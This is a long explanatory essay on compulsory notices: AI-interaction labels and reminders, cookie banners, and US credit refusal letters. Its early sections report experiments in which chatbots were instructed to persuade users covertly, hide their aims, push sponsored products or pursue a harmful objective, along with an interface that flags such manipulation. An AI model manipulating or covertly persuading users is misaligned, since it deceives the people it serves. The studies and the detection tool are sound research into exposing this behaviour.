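The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed to their third group cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People who had read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. Once they were free to leave, after two compulsory rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice.

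It's harder to know which part of the notice caused the effect, since it revealed the chatbot's position, its method and its orders to conceal its goal all at once. Everyone in the experiment, including people who got no notice, had already read that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they had some idea of its purpose. The halving was therefore probably due largely to the discovery that the chatbot had orders to hide that purpose, which no campaign would volunteer. A notice that a campaign might actually use, such as "This assistant works for us and will try to persuade you", could have a much weaker effect.

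Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive afterwards. They randomly chose a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People picked one 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The researchers warned another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on each of them. This group still picked a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the chatbot group without a warning.

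Measured against the 20% expected by chance, the warning and labels removed about a seventh of the chatbot's influence, compared with about half in the UK experiment. Several things could explain the gap. Online shoppers have seen the word "sponsored" thousands of times and may have learned to ignore it. A label also doesn't show how the chatbot is pushing, and people who want a good novel may not mind that someone paid to have it recommended. Participants were about equally willing to keep their book rather than take a dollar, however they had chosen it. But after the researchers explained the experiment, about 5% of the people in each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade switched to the dollar, even in the group that had seen the labels. Some people in that group evidently hadn't connected the labels with the chatbot's attempts to persuade them. Only about a third of the books the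 group named as promoted really were, counting people who noticed nothing as having named none correctly.

The chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when Salvi and colleagues told it to hide its aim. People picked those books only 40.7% of the time, though this was still about twice the rate expected by chance, and hardly anyone could tell which books it had favoured. A seller might well prefer pushing hard in the open to pushing gently in secret, since an honest label reduces sales so little.

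A more detailed form of disclosure is to comment on the conversation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that marks manipulative passages in a chatbot's replies, names the tactic, such as flattery or false urgency, and explains whose interest it may serve. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Participants who used the interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who used the same chatbot without it. They also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased and the chatbot itself as less ethical and reliable.

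The interface worked partly because of what Smith and colleagues learned from twelve earlier interviews. People rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic so far, because they found it overwhelming, but they noticed short tags directly under the suspicious message. One interviewee said the tag named a pressure they had felt but couldn't explain. The interviews also showed that the interface added little when the chatbot was so crude that people saw through it anyway, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. That was a sensible test, and it means that the 78% applies to manipulation people would otherwise miss, much as the 80% drop in loan sales applied to a voice people would otherwise have taken for human.

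Outside an experiment, whoever discloses a chatbot's purpose has to know what it is. The company that runs the chatbot knows, but a company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to describe its tactics honestly, and an outside tool would have to infer the purpose from the replies. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want rules on disclosing purpose to be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, where they use personal data to target people, to explain the main targeting criteria.

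Telling people about a chatbot's slant can make it less persuasive, even when the notice doesn't mention a sponsor. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who perceived a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. This caution is healthy if the perception is accurate, but if a rival has spread it falsely, people lose a source that might have corrected them.

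### What the discloser loses

People who have to disclose their use of AI also react to the consequences of doing so. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on how people see someone who admits to having used AI in their work. The disclosers included professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In all thirteen experiments, those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that using AI for the task isn't quite legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology and think AI is accurate. It also occurred whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was phrased.

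A disclosure of this kind is not an AI-interaction notice, because the other party is still a person. A professor who says that AI helped with the grading is closer to giving an automated-decision notice. But the loss of trust gives anyone who uses AI a reason to keep quiet, and the lender's sales figures show a financial reason to do the same. Schilke and Reimann found one reason to disclose, which is that people lose even more trust when someone else exposes them. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers clients' trust in an analyst by 10 points and that exposure would lower it by 20. She can then expect to lose less trust by staying silent if she thinks the chance of exposure is below one half, which it probably is for a report that AI helped to draft.

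*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which strangers played games with each other. People were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. When they weren't sure, they behaved normally, and many of them handed their own decisions to the AI without telling anyone.

A law can change this calculation by adding a fine to the other consequences of being caught and by binding everyone at once. If every lender has to announce that its caller is a machine, an honest lender no longer loses business to a silent one. Disclosure still puts customers off when it is compulsory, but the effect falls on all lenders alike.

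Companies also have less and less reason to hide that a chatbot is an AI where people recognise it anyway. In the UK experiment, the AI label did not hurt the campaign. The notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions did, because people who read it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Companies therefore have more reason to hide a chatbot's aims than the fact that it is an AI, but the text of Article 50(1) requires them to disclose only that fact.

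### Reminders for people who already know

New York requires reminders every three hours, and California requires them for minors. The people who get these reminders have usually chosen to use a chatbot, so by the calculation above a reminder should have almost no effect, because there is no belief for it to change. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who research public health and media, argue that reminders could do harm.

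Laestadius and Campos-Castillo question the value of such reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's release *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Lawmakers assume that people will grow less attached to a chatbot if they are repeatedly reminded that it has no feelings. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reply that people in relationships with chatbots already know this, as several studies have found, and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone tends to create closeness, so a reminder could even strengthen the attachment. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that they also worry that people may reveal intimate matters without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

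They also argue that reminders can cause distress, because people who get comfort from a chatbot are often sad that it isn't human, and a reminder can bring that sadness back at a bad moment. Laestadius thinks that someone who already feels isolated may feel even lonelier when reminded that their one source of support isn't a person. The two researchers warn that in the most serious cases, a reminder could add to the risk of suicide. They do not want to abolish reminders. They expect the risk to depend on the topic, with little harm in a casual chat and more when a lonely user is looking for support, and they want research on when companies should send or pause reminders. MSUToday (2026), from Campos-Castillo's university, adds that they want to identify the best phrasing.

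There is good experimental evidence that people who know they are talking to an AI grow more attached to it over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each week they asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, this sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. Participants also felt less understood over the four weeks, and the conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological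 or social health.

Other results are less alarming. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a follow-up four weeks later. However, volunteers paid to chat for ten minutes a day are quite different from people who seek out a companion because they are lonely.

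Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness, and that those who did so reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. All of them knew that Replika was a program, but someone can know that and still feel that it cares about them. "You are talking to an AI" addresses only what they know. A notice such as "This program does not miss you when you are away" would address the feeling, but it is the kind of sentence that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear would hurt a lonely person most.

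Reminders may still be useful. People who know they are talking to an AI can momentarily forget it, especially late at night during an absorbing conversation, and a message that interrupts them may give them a chance to stop, whatever its content. Children and people with dementia may not retain the fact at all, in which case the argument that users already know doesn't apply.

Some researchers would time the notices by what happens in the conversation. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often come to rely on AI emotionally after using it for ordinary tasks, and that laws like California's SB 243 miss this because they focus on products built for companionship. It proposes that chatbots notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and tell new users at the outset that relying on AI for such support may reduce their preference for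 human company. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the point about scope, since a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of these had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. However, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider reminders that a chatbot is not human riskiest when a conversation turns emotional. A notice about how reliance can grow might be easier to hear at that moment, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

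Gausen and colleagues treat disclosure on request as a minimum guarantee, separate from reminders at fixed intervals. It lets the user choose when to be told. A person who asks an AI companion whether it is real at least half wants to know, and a truthful answer can be gentle. Supporters and opponents of reminders needn't disagree about this, since opponents object to telling people something they haven't asked about when they are least able to bear it.

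On the first evening that the widower writes to "Helen", a notice that she is an AI would tell him something he would certainly want to know before confiding anything. By the fortieth evening he knows, and the notice has become a reminder. It might keep him from depending too much on the program, sadden him, or go unread, as notices that people see every day often do. The experiments on labels don't show which of these happens, because they measured a single short conversation. The trials of companion chatbots lasted for weeks but didn't compare people who received reminders with people who didn't.

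By early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial that makes this comparison. Evidence that users already know they are talking to an AI suggests that reminders won't weaken attachment by informing them. The claim that reminders cause harm has much less support, because it rests on studies of how people feel about their chatbots rather than of what happened to people who got reminders. New York and California have set a three-hour interval in law, but neither lawmakers nor their critics know whether it helps or harms users.

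## What do cookie banners show about notices that ask for a click?

AI labels are too new for there to be years of evidence on how millions of people respond to them, but cookie banners are a close comparison. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies keep her logged in or remember her shopping basket, while others let advertising companies follow her from site to site. Under a 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a website must give clear information and get consent before it stores any cookie it doesn't strictly need. Since 2018, the GDPR has required that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

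A cookie banner has to inform visitors and let them refuse as easily as they can agree, while an AI-interaction notice only has to inform them. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 62% of popular European websites showed a cookie notice by mid-2018, and the Austrian privacy group noyb estimates that people click on these notices billions of times a year. Probably no other compulsory notice has reached so many people so often. QuantCast, a large supplier of ready-made banners, reported that more than 90% of users agreed to the use of their data, but experiments show that such figures depend heavily on the banner.

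### How the design changes the answer

For four months from November 2018, Utz and colleagues varied the banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. They told each visitor about the study only after the visitor had clicked or 30 seconds had passed.

Researchers first tested where to put a plain cookie notice with an "accept" and a "decline" button. Of the visitors shown each version, 37.1% responded to a box in the bottom left corner, 9.6% to a bar along the bottom, and 2.9% to a bar along the top. The box probably did best because it covered the text people had come to read.

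One experiment compared lists of cookie categories with the boxes already ticked and with the boxes empty. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% (two of 1,239 people) when they were empty. Cookiebot, which supplies cookie notices, had logs of three million such decisions on 2,000 websites, where 98.84% accepted with ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. These percentages don't measure what visitors want, because most visitors evidently pressed the button without changing the boxes. They also leave out people who ignored the notice. When those people are counted, only about 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users in the experiment accepted everything, even with every box ticked.

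The wording mattered much less. In a third experiment, mentioning "cookies" rather than "your data" made little difference, and a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect. Only 110 visitors answered a follow-up survey, so its results are suggestive at best. Of the 61 who had clicked on the notice, 44 said it annoyed them, 13 said they had clicked out of habit, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Almost a quarter of respondents thought they had to accept cookies to use the site.

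EU law forbids many of the designs that raise acceptance. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked how many banners complied. In September 2019, when EU law still applied in the United Kingdom, their software visited the country's 10,000 most popular websites and analysed 680 banners from the five largest suppliers. To meet the minimum requirements, a banner had to ask for consent by a clear action, make refusing everything take no more clicks than accepting everything, and leave all optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and almost a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent. True compliance was probably lower, because the software didn't check the colours of the buttons or whether the site obeyed a refusal.

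*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review, describes a manual inspection of 300 news sites that found manipulative designs on 297. Regulators have punished some of these designs. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google, whose notice showed the option to refuse only after an extra click.

Nouwens and colleagues also tested the effect of that extra click. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added banners to the websites they normally visited, and each person answered 32 banners. Moving "reject all" off the first screen raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly young and well educated, so a larger experiment gives better evidence.

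*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used the same method with 563 Americans. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. On each new site, an extension showed them one of six banner designs and passed their choice on to the site where it could. When the banner offered every option openly, participants accepted all cookies in 65% of their choices on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing, so many people seem not to mind cookies much.

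Hiding "reject all" behind a settings button cut refusals from 24% to about 6% on the assigned sites, and from 14% to about 5% in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points, because some people closed the banner or chose a few categories instead. Both rises were well below the one in the smaller study. Hiding "accept all", which no real website does, lowered acceptance by 46 and 43 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons moved acceptance by less than 4 points. A regulator with limited time should therefore check how many clicks each choice takes before it looks at button colours.

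Farronato and colleagues also asked people what would happen if they closed a banner with the X in the corner. More than half (52.2%) believed this refused cookies, but American websites normally treat it as acceptance.

### What people read

The banners in Nouwens and colleagues' survey listed a median of 315 companies that might receive the visitor's data. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words. Someone who wanted to give informed consent, as the law requires, would need half an hour per website to read them. In the experiment, 93.1% of interactions never went past the first page of the banner, and only 17 of 1,280 answers selected specific purposes or companies. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything a user has to click to reach "might as well not exist".

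Shoppers treat contracts the same way. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. This undermines the economic theory that a minority of careful readers can protect everyone else because sellers don't want to lose their business. When only one or two shoppers per thousand look at the terms, a seller has very little business to lose by making them worse.

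People may not read a notice because it is too long to be worth the time, but habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition, affects short notices too. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings whose appearance changed held people's attention longer.

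Habits people learn from one kind of notice can also carry over to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent box to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who presumably cared more about privacy than most people. The more the box resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users agreed. They had apparently learned from years of licence agreements to click "accept" so they could continue.

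Farronato and colleagues' results were more mixed. Half of their participants saw a banner at most every ten minutes and the other half at most every hour, and the two groups made similar choices. But over the week, people increasingly closed banners without choosing. The researchers estimated that participants found closing a banner less attractive than clicking "reject" on the first day but more attractive by the third. Perhaps even the slower schedule was frequent enough to wear people out, in which case spacing notices an hour apart would achieve little.

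### Apple's single question

Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites has had to ask permission through a box that Apple designs. The box has one question and two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the app can't show the box again or get the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. Users can also refuse every app at once with a switch in the settings.

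According to an industry figure that Farronato and colleagues cite, about 44% of users agreed to tracking through Apple's prompt as of 2024. More than half refused, a far higher share than even a neutral cookie banner gets. Refusing is easy and effective, but that may not fully explain the difference. Farronato and colleagues note that Apple's wording discourages sharing and that people may find some phone data, such as their location, more sensitive than their browsing. Apple also puts the refusal first. France's competition authority fined Apple in 2025 over how the prompt worked alongside apps' own consent boxes, partly because users could refuse once but had to agree twice.

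So 44% is no better a measure of what people want than QuantCast's 90%. In both cases, the answers leaned towards the interest of whoever designed the question. Websites earn money when visitors say yes. Apple gains nothing directly when its users let other companies track them, and it competes with some of those companies for advertising.

### Where the plan to cut banners stands

Asking people only once could reduce the damage. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every website showed a banner, an American would spend about six and a half minutes a week on them, time the researchers value at $4. In their model, a single choice in the browser would leave each user $3.70 a week better off than even the best banner, and this held for people who like to decide site by site. The figure depends on valuing every second at the average wage, which is high for time that people mostly spend idly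 browsing. Still, about 62% of participants said they preferred a setting in the browser.

The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, describes one-click choices and preferences that users save in their browsers. Websites would have had to obey the browser's signal. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a website could not have asked again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal.

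On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their own position, which dropped the browser signal. Germany and France had led the resistance, warning of harm to the European economy, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In September, nineteen digital-rights groups had urged lawmakers to keep the plan, which they considered the package's only real simplification, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

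The governments' version keeps banners but gives websites fewer reasons to show them. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) lists six purposes that would need no consent, including a site's own anonymous visitor statistics and measuring adverts that match only the page on display. Visitors would be able to refuse with one click, and a site would have to wait four months before asking again. This would end the practice of making people click more than once to refuse, which is the trick with the clearest evidence against it. But the evidence on habituation gives no reason to think people would give much thought to a question that each of fifty websites asks every four months.

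None of this is law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament, which has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin. Rudl expects that in February 2027. Once the law enters into force, countries would have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law, so Europeans will probably see the present banners until about 2029.

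### The case against compulsory notices

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, would see cookie banners as one more example of the general failure of required notices. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that lawmakers should mostly stop trying to protect people by requiring companies to inform them. Such a rule works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to decide better. People also dislike making decisions about matters they don't know well, and even a good notice competes with hundreds of others for their attention. Lawmakers keep adding notices anyway because notices look cheap, offend almost nobody, and let them put off rules that would do more.

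Ryan Calo answered an older form of this argument in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012). In his view, critics have mostly shown that long texts fail, and lawmakers have hardly tried the alternatives. For example, a phone camera's shutter sound lets people nearby know that someone is taking a photograph without making them read anything. On this view, a banner that hides the option to refuse and lists 315 companies is weak evidence about how well a short, clear and honest notice would work.

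Both sides can cite cookie banners as evidence. Calo's side can point out that nearly nine in ten of the banners Nouwens and colleagues examined broke the law's basic requirements, so they are a poor test of what the law asked for. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that these failures support their argument, because the law left the notices to companies that lose money when the notices work, which made bad design likely. They could add that a theory of good notices has to explain who will write them. This reply is strong where the company wants people to misunderstand, but weaker where the company has little at stake or a regulator can check the notice as easily as a program can count clicks.

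### What carries over to notices about AI

The share of people who accept cookies is not evidence of how people respond to "You are chatting with an AI", because a cookie banner asks for permission and an AI label usually offers no choice except to leave. Someone who reads the label and keeps chatting hasn't agreed to anything, and hasn't ignored the label either.

A customer is very unlikely to find a label inside a menu. Position probably matters too, but Utz and colleagues counted clicks, and a person can read a bar at the top of the screen without clicking it. Still, 20 of the 49 survey respondents who hadn't clicked said they had never seen the notice. A sentence in the chat itself, where the customer is already reading, avoids much of this problem. Böhme and Köpsell's results are a reason not to put the label in a pop-up with an "OK" button. It would look like a cookie banner, so people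 would dismiss it, and some might think they had consented to something.

Habituation is probably less of a problem for the first label in a new conversation than for a reminder every three hours, and even less of one for a refusal letter, which most people seldom receive. The European Commission advises tying reminders to events to prevent "banner blindness", which fits the finding that people pay attention to warnings for longer if the warnings vary.

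Companies will cheat more when an honest notice would hurt them more. If website owners are any guide, companies will mostly comply with plain AI labels, which didn't hurt the campaign in the UK experiment, but will bury any notice of what their chatbots are trying to do. A rule that requires a company to disclose whom its chatbot serves will therefore need automated checks like those Nouwens and colleagues ran, and fines large enough to deter cheating.

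The banner experiments apply almost directly to AI notices that ask for a click, such as the opt-out from automated decisions under California's new privacy rules. Suppose a landlord's application page tells Ruth that software will assess her, and that she can refuse this by opening "More information" and then "Your choices". The landlord saves money if she doesn't refuse. Judging by the experiments, few applicants will get that far, and the landlord may later cite the small number of opt-outs as proof that tenants like being assessed by software. The same problem arises when a chatbot offers a human agent only at the bottom of its third menu.

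## What do the refusal notices required of US lenders achieve?

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, so their letters, which the law calls adverse-action notices, are one of the longest-running tests of what a compulsory explanation does. Unlike cookie banners, which usually interrupt people trying to get to something else and which most learn to dismiss, these letters come rarely and concern something the reader wanted enough to apply for.

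### Two laws in one letter

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to deal with files that companies kept on people who had often never seen them. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a company that refuses someone wholly or partly because of a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's, must notify that person. The notice must name the bureau, disclose any credit score the company used, and explain that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. The person then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of the report, and can dispute anything in it that is wrong or incomplete. Employers, insurers and landlords must give the same notice. The 1970 Act doesn't require any of them to explain their reasoning, because it is meant to get people to check their files.

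Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group that represents critics of the Act's newest rules, describes it as the first law against lending discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In that year's Senate report, senators predicted that this requirement would discourage discrimination. They also hoped, in a passage quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, that applicants who learned that a recent change of job or too much existing debt had counted against them would know what to work on. The senators also expected reasons to help when a lender had acted on wrong information.

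Banks usually combine the two notices in one letter, and Ruth needs both. She learns from the bank's reason that a default counted against her, but not which loan it was on or who reported it. The other notice gives the name of the bureau, and she can find the entry in its free report. If she had only the bureau's name, she would have to read the whole report without knowing which entry led the bank to refuse her.

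Once she disputes the default, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it can't verify. But neither law requires the bank to reconsider her application, so she has to reapply or persuade someone at the bank to reopen the case. Colorado's draft rules would require the bank to rerun the decision with the corrected data.

### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, now writes Regulation B, which puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days to answer a request, so an applicant who asks on the last day might not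 learn the reasons until four months after applying. Many people will presumably never ask, if they treat these notices as they treat cookie banners.

Under Regulation B, a lender can't give its "internal standards or policies" or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason for a refusal, because both statements are too vague. A scoring model refuses people by putting them below the cut-off, so "you did not reach our minimum score" only repeats the refusal. A bank could send that sentence to thousands of people with different problems, and none of them would learn what to dispute or improve. Senators complained about this kind of letter in 1976, when they described applicants "told only that they do not meet a particular creditor's standards".

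The 1970 Act does require the letter to include the score itself, along with up to four factors that lowered it (or five, if one is the number of recent credit enquiries). According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, listing those factors does not replace giving the lender's own reasons. For example, a bureau's score usually leaves out income, which was half of Ruth's problem.

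The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived there too briefly or how long would have been enough. This is enough to prompt an applicant to check a fact, but much less useful to someone who wants to qualify next year. The lender must name the factor it actually used, even if its connection to repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

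A person who gets a worse deal is sometimes owed no reasons. If Ruth's bank had offered her $7,000 instead of the $12,000 she asked for, and she had accepted, the decision would not have counted as a refusal under Regulation B, and the bank would not have had to explain it. If a car dealer sends her application to five lenders and she takes the only offer that comes back, Regulation B doesn't require the other four to notify her either. In both cases the false default could cost her money without her finding out about it.

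### Two circulars and their withdrawal

Some lenders now use models so complicated that their own staff can't easily say why an applicant was refused. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. If a model prevents a lender from giving accurate reasons, the lender may not use it for credit decisions. A footnote adds that lenders who use a separate program to work out the reasons must be able to check its results against the model.

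Many lenders use a standard form that lists common reasons for refusal, with a box beside each. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first posted in September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest box when the real reason wasn't on the list. If a lender refused someone because a model counted her profession against her, it would probably break the law by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if it treated her profession as a sign of what she would earn. She might then spend a year looking for better-paid work in the same field, only to be refused again.

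The CFPB took a similar view of lenders who watch what their customers buy. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another federal consumer agency, accused the card company CompuCredit of cutting the credit of people who had used their cards at places such as pawnshops and night clubs. The CFPB thought that a lender doing this today could not simply give "purchasing history" as the reason and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

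The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that the agency gave general reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only when this would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. The agency did not argue that the circulars had misread the law, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the documents.

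NCLC writes for lawyers who sue lenders, so it has a reason to play down the withdrawal of the circulars, but the text of the rule supports its main point. The circulars never had the force of law. Regulation B bans lenders from giving failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason for a refusal, an appendix to it warns against checking the closest reason on the sample form, and the official commentary requires lenders to name the factors actually scored. Nothing in the rule exempts complicated models. The withdrawal removed some useful examples and a clear statement of how the agency would apply the rule to AI, but it did not allow lenders to give vaguer reasons.

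The larger loss may be of examiners who check the reasons lenders give. An applicant can sue a lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for failing to give proper reasons, but first she has to suspect that the reasons are false. Ruth can recognise a false claim that she defaulted, because she knows whether she repaid the loan, but she can't tell whether the model really used her income or her occupation. An examiner who can ask for the model and its records is much better placed to find out, so the retreat from enforcement matters most for errors that applicants can't see.

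### Discrimination claims since July 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test" (also known as disparate impact). A lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a practice hurt a protected group disproportionately and the lender had no good business reason for it, or could have met the same need in a less harmful way. The CFPB removed the test in a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The new text, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), says that the Act does not provide for the test. A lender that uses an apparently neutral factor now breaks the rule only if it designed or applied that factor as a stand-in for something like race or sex, intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

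The CFPB had changed its practice before it changed the rule. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that its examiners were already looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The FTC also stopped enforcing claims based on effects in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

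The section of Regulation B on refusal letters did not change, but the letters are now less useful to someone who suspects discrimination. Suppose a bank's model lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, and many more women than men have taken years off to raise children. A woman whose letter listed "gaps in employment" could once have argued that the factor hurt women disproportionately. Her lawyer would still have needed figures on other applicants, but would have known from the letter which factor to investigate. Under the new rule, she has to show that the bank chose the factor in order to disadvantage women, and the bank can truthfully name the factor without revealing its motive.

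The letter can still expose a false reason. If a lender tells a Black applicant that he hasn't been in his job long enough, and he knows that a white colleague who started the same week got the loan, he has evidence that the stated reason is an excuse. But few people know how their colleagues' loan applications went, so the letter rarely helps prove discrimination. Its other purposes are to help people correct errors and to show them what to improve.

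Applicants can still bring some claims based on the effects of a lender's practices. According to NCLC, people refused a mortgage can use the Fair Housing Act, and some states have laws that cover car loans and credit cards. Courts may also read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently from the CFPB, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

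Two lawsuits ask courts to strike the new rule down. Fair-housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias filed the first in Washington in May. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers filed the second suit on 29 October. Even if the challengers win, applicants refused in the meantime may get nothing, because the Act protects lenders who relied in good faith on a rule that a court later overturns.

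### Do the letters help anyone?

A refusal letter leads to the correction of a wrong refusal only if seven steps succeed. The applicant has to open it, understand the reason, order the credit report, spot the mistake and dispute it. The bureau then has to correct the file, and a lender has to approve the loan. If two-thirds of those who reached each step got through it, only about 6% of applicants would end up with a loan. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, but they show how a letter that works reasonably well at every stage could still achieve little overall.

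The best-known figures on mistakes in credit reports come from a 2012 FTC study, in which an assistant helped each of 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus for errors. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% disputed an error and got a bureau to change a report. About 13% saw their credit score change, and for about 5% the score rose enough to move them into a category that lenders consider less risky, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

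Mistakes are probably more common among applicants whom a lender has just refused than among these people. Suppose a lender would approve 700 of 1,000 applicants if every file were accurate. If errors push 5% of those 700 below the cut-off, the lender refuses 335 people instead of 300, and 35 of them, or about one in ten, should have got the loan. The real share might be smaller, since a change of category doesn't always decide an application, but the same reasoning applies to any lender that relies on the files. Refusal letters therefore go to the people most likely to have errors to correct.

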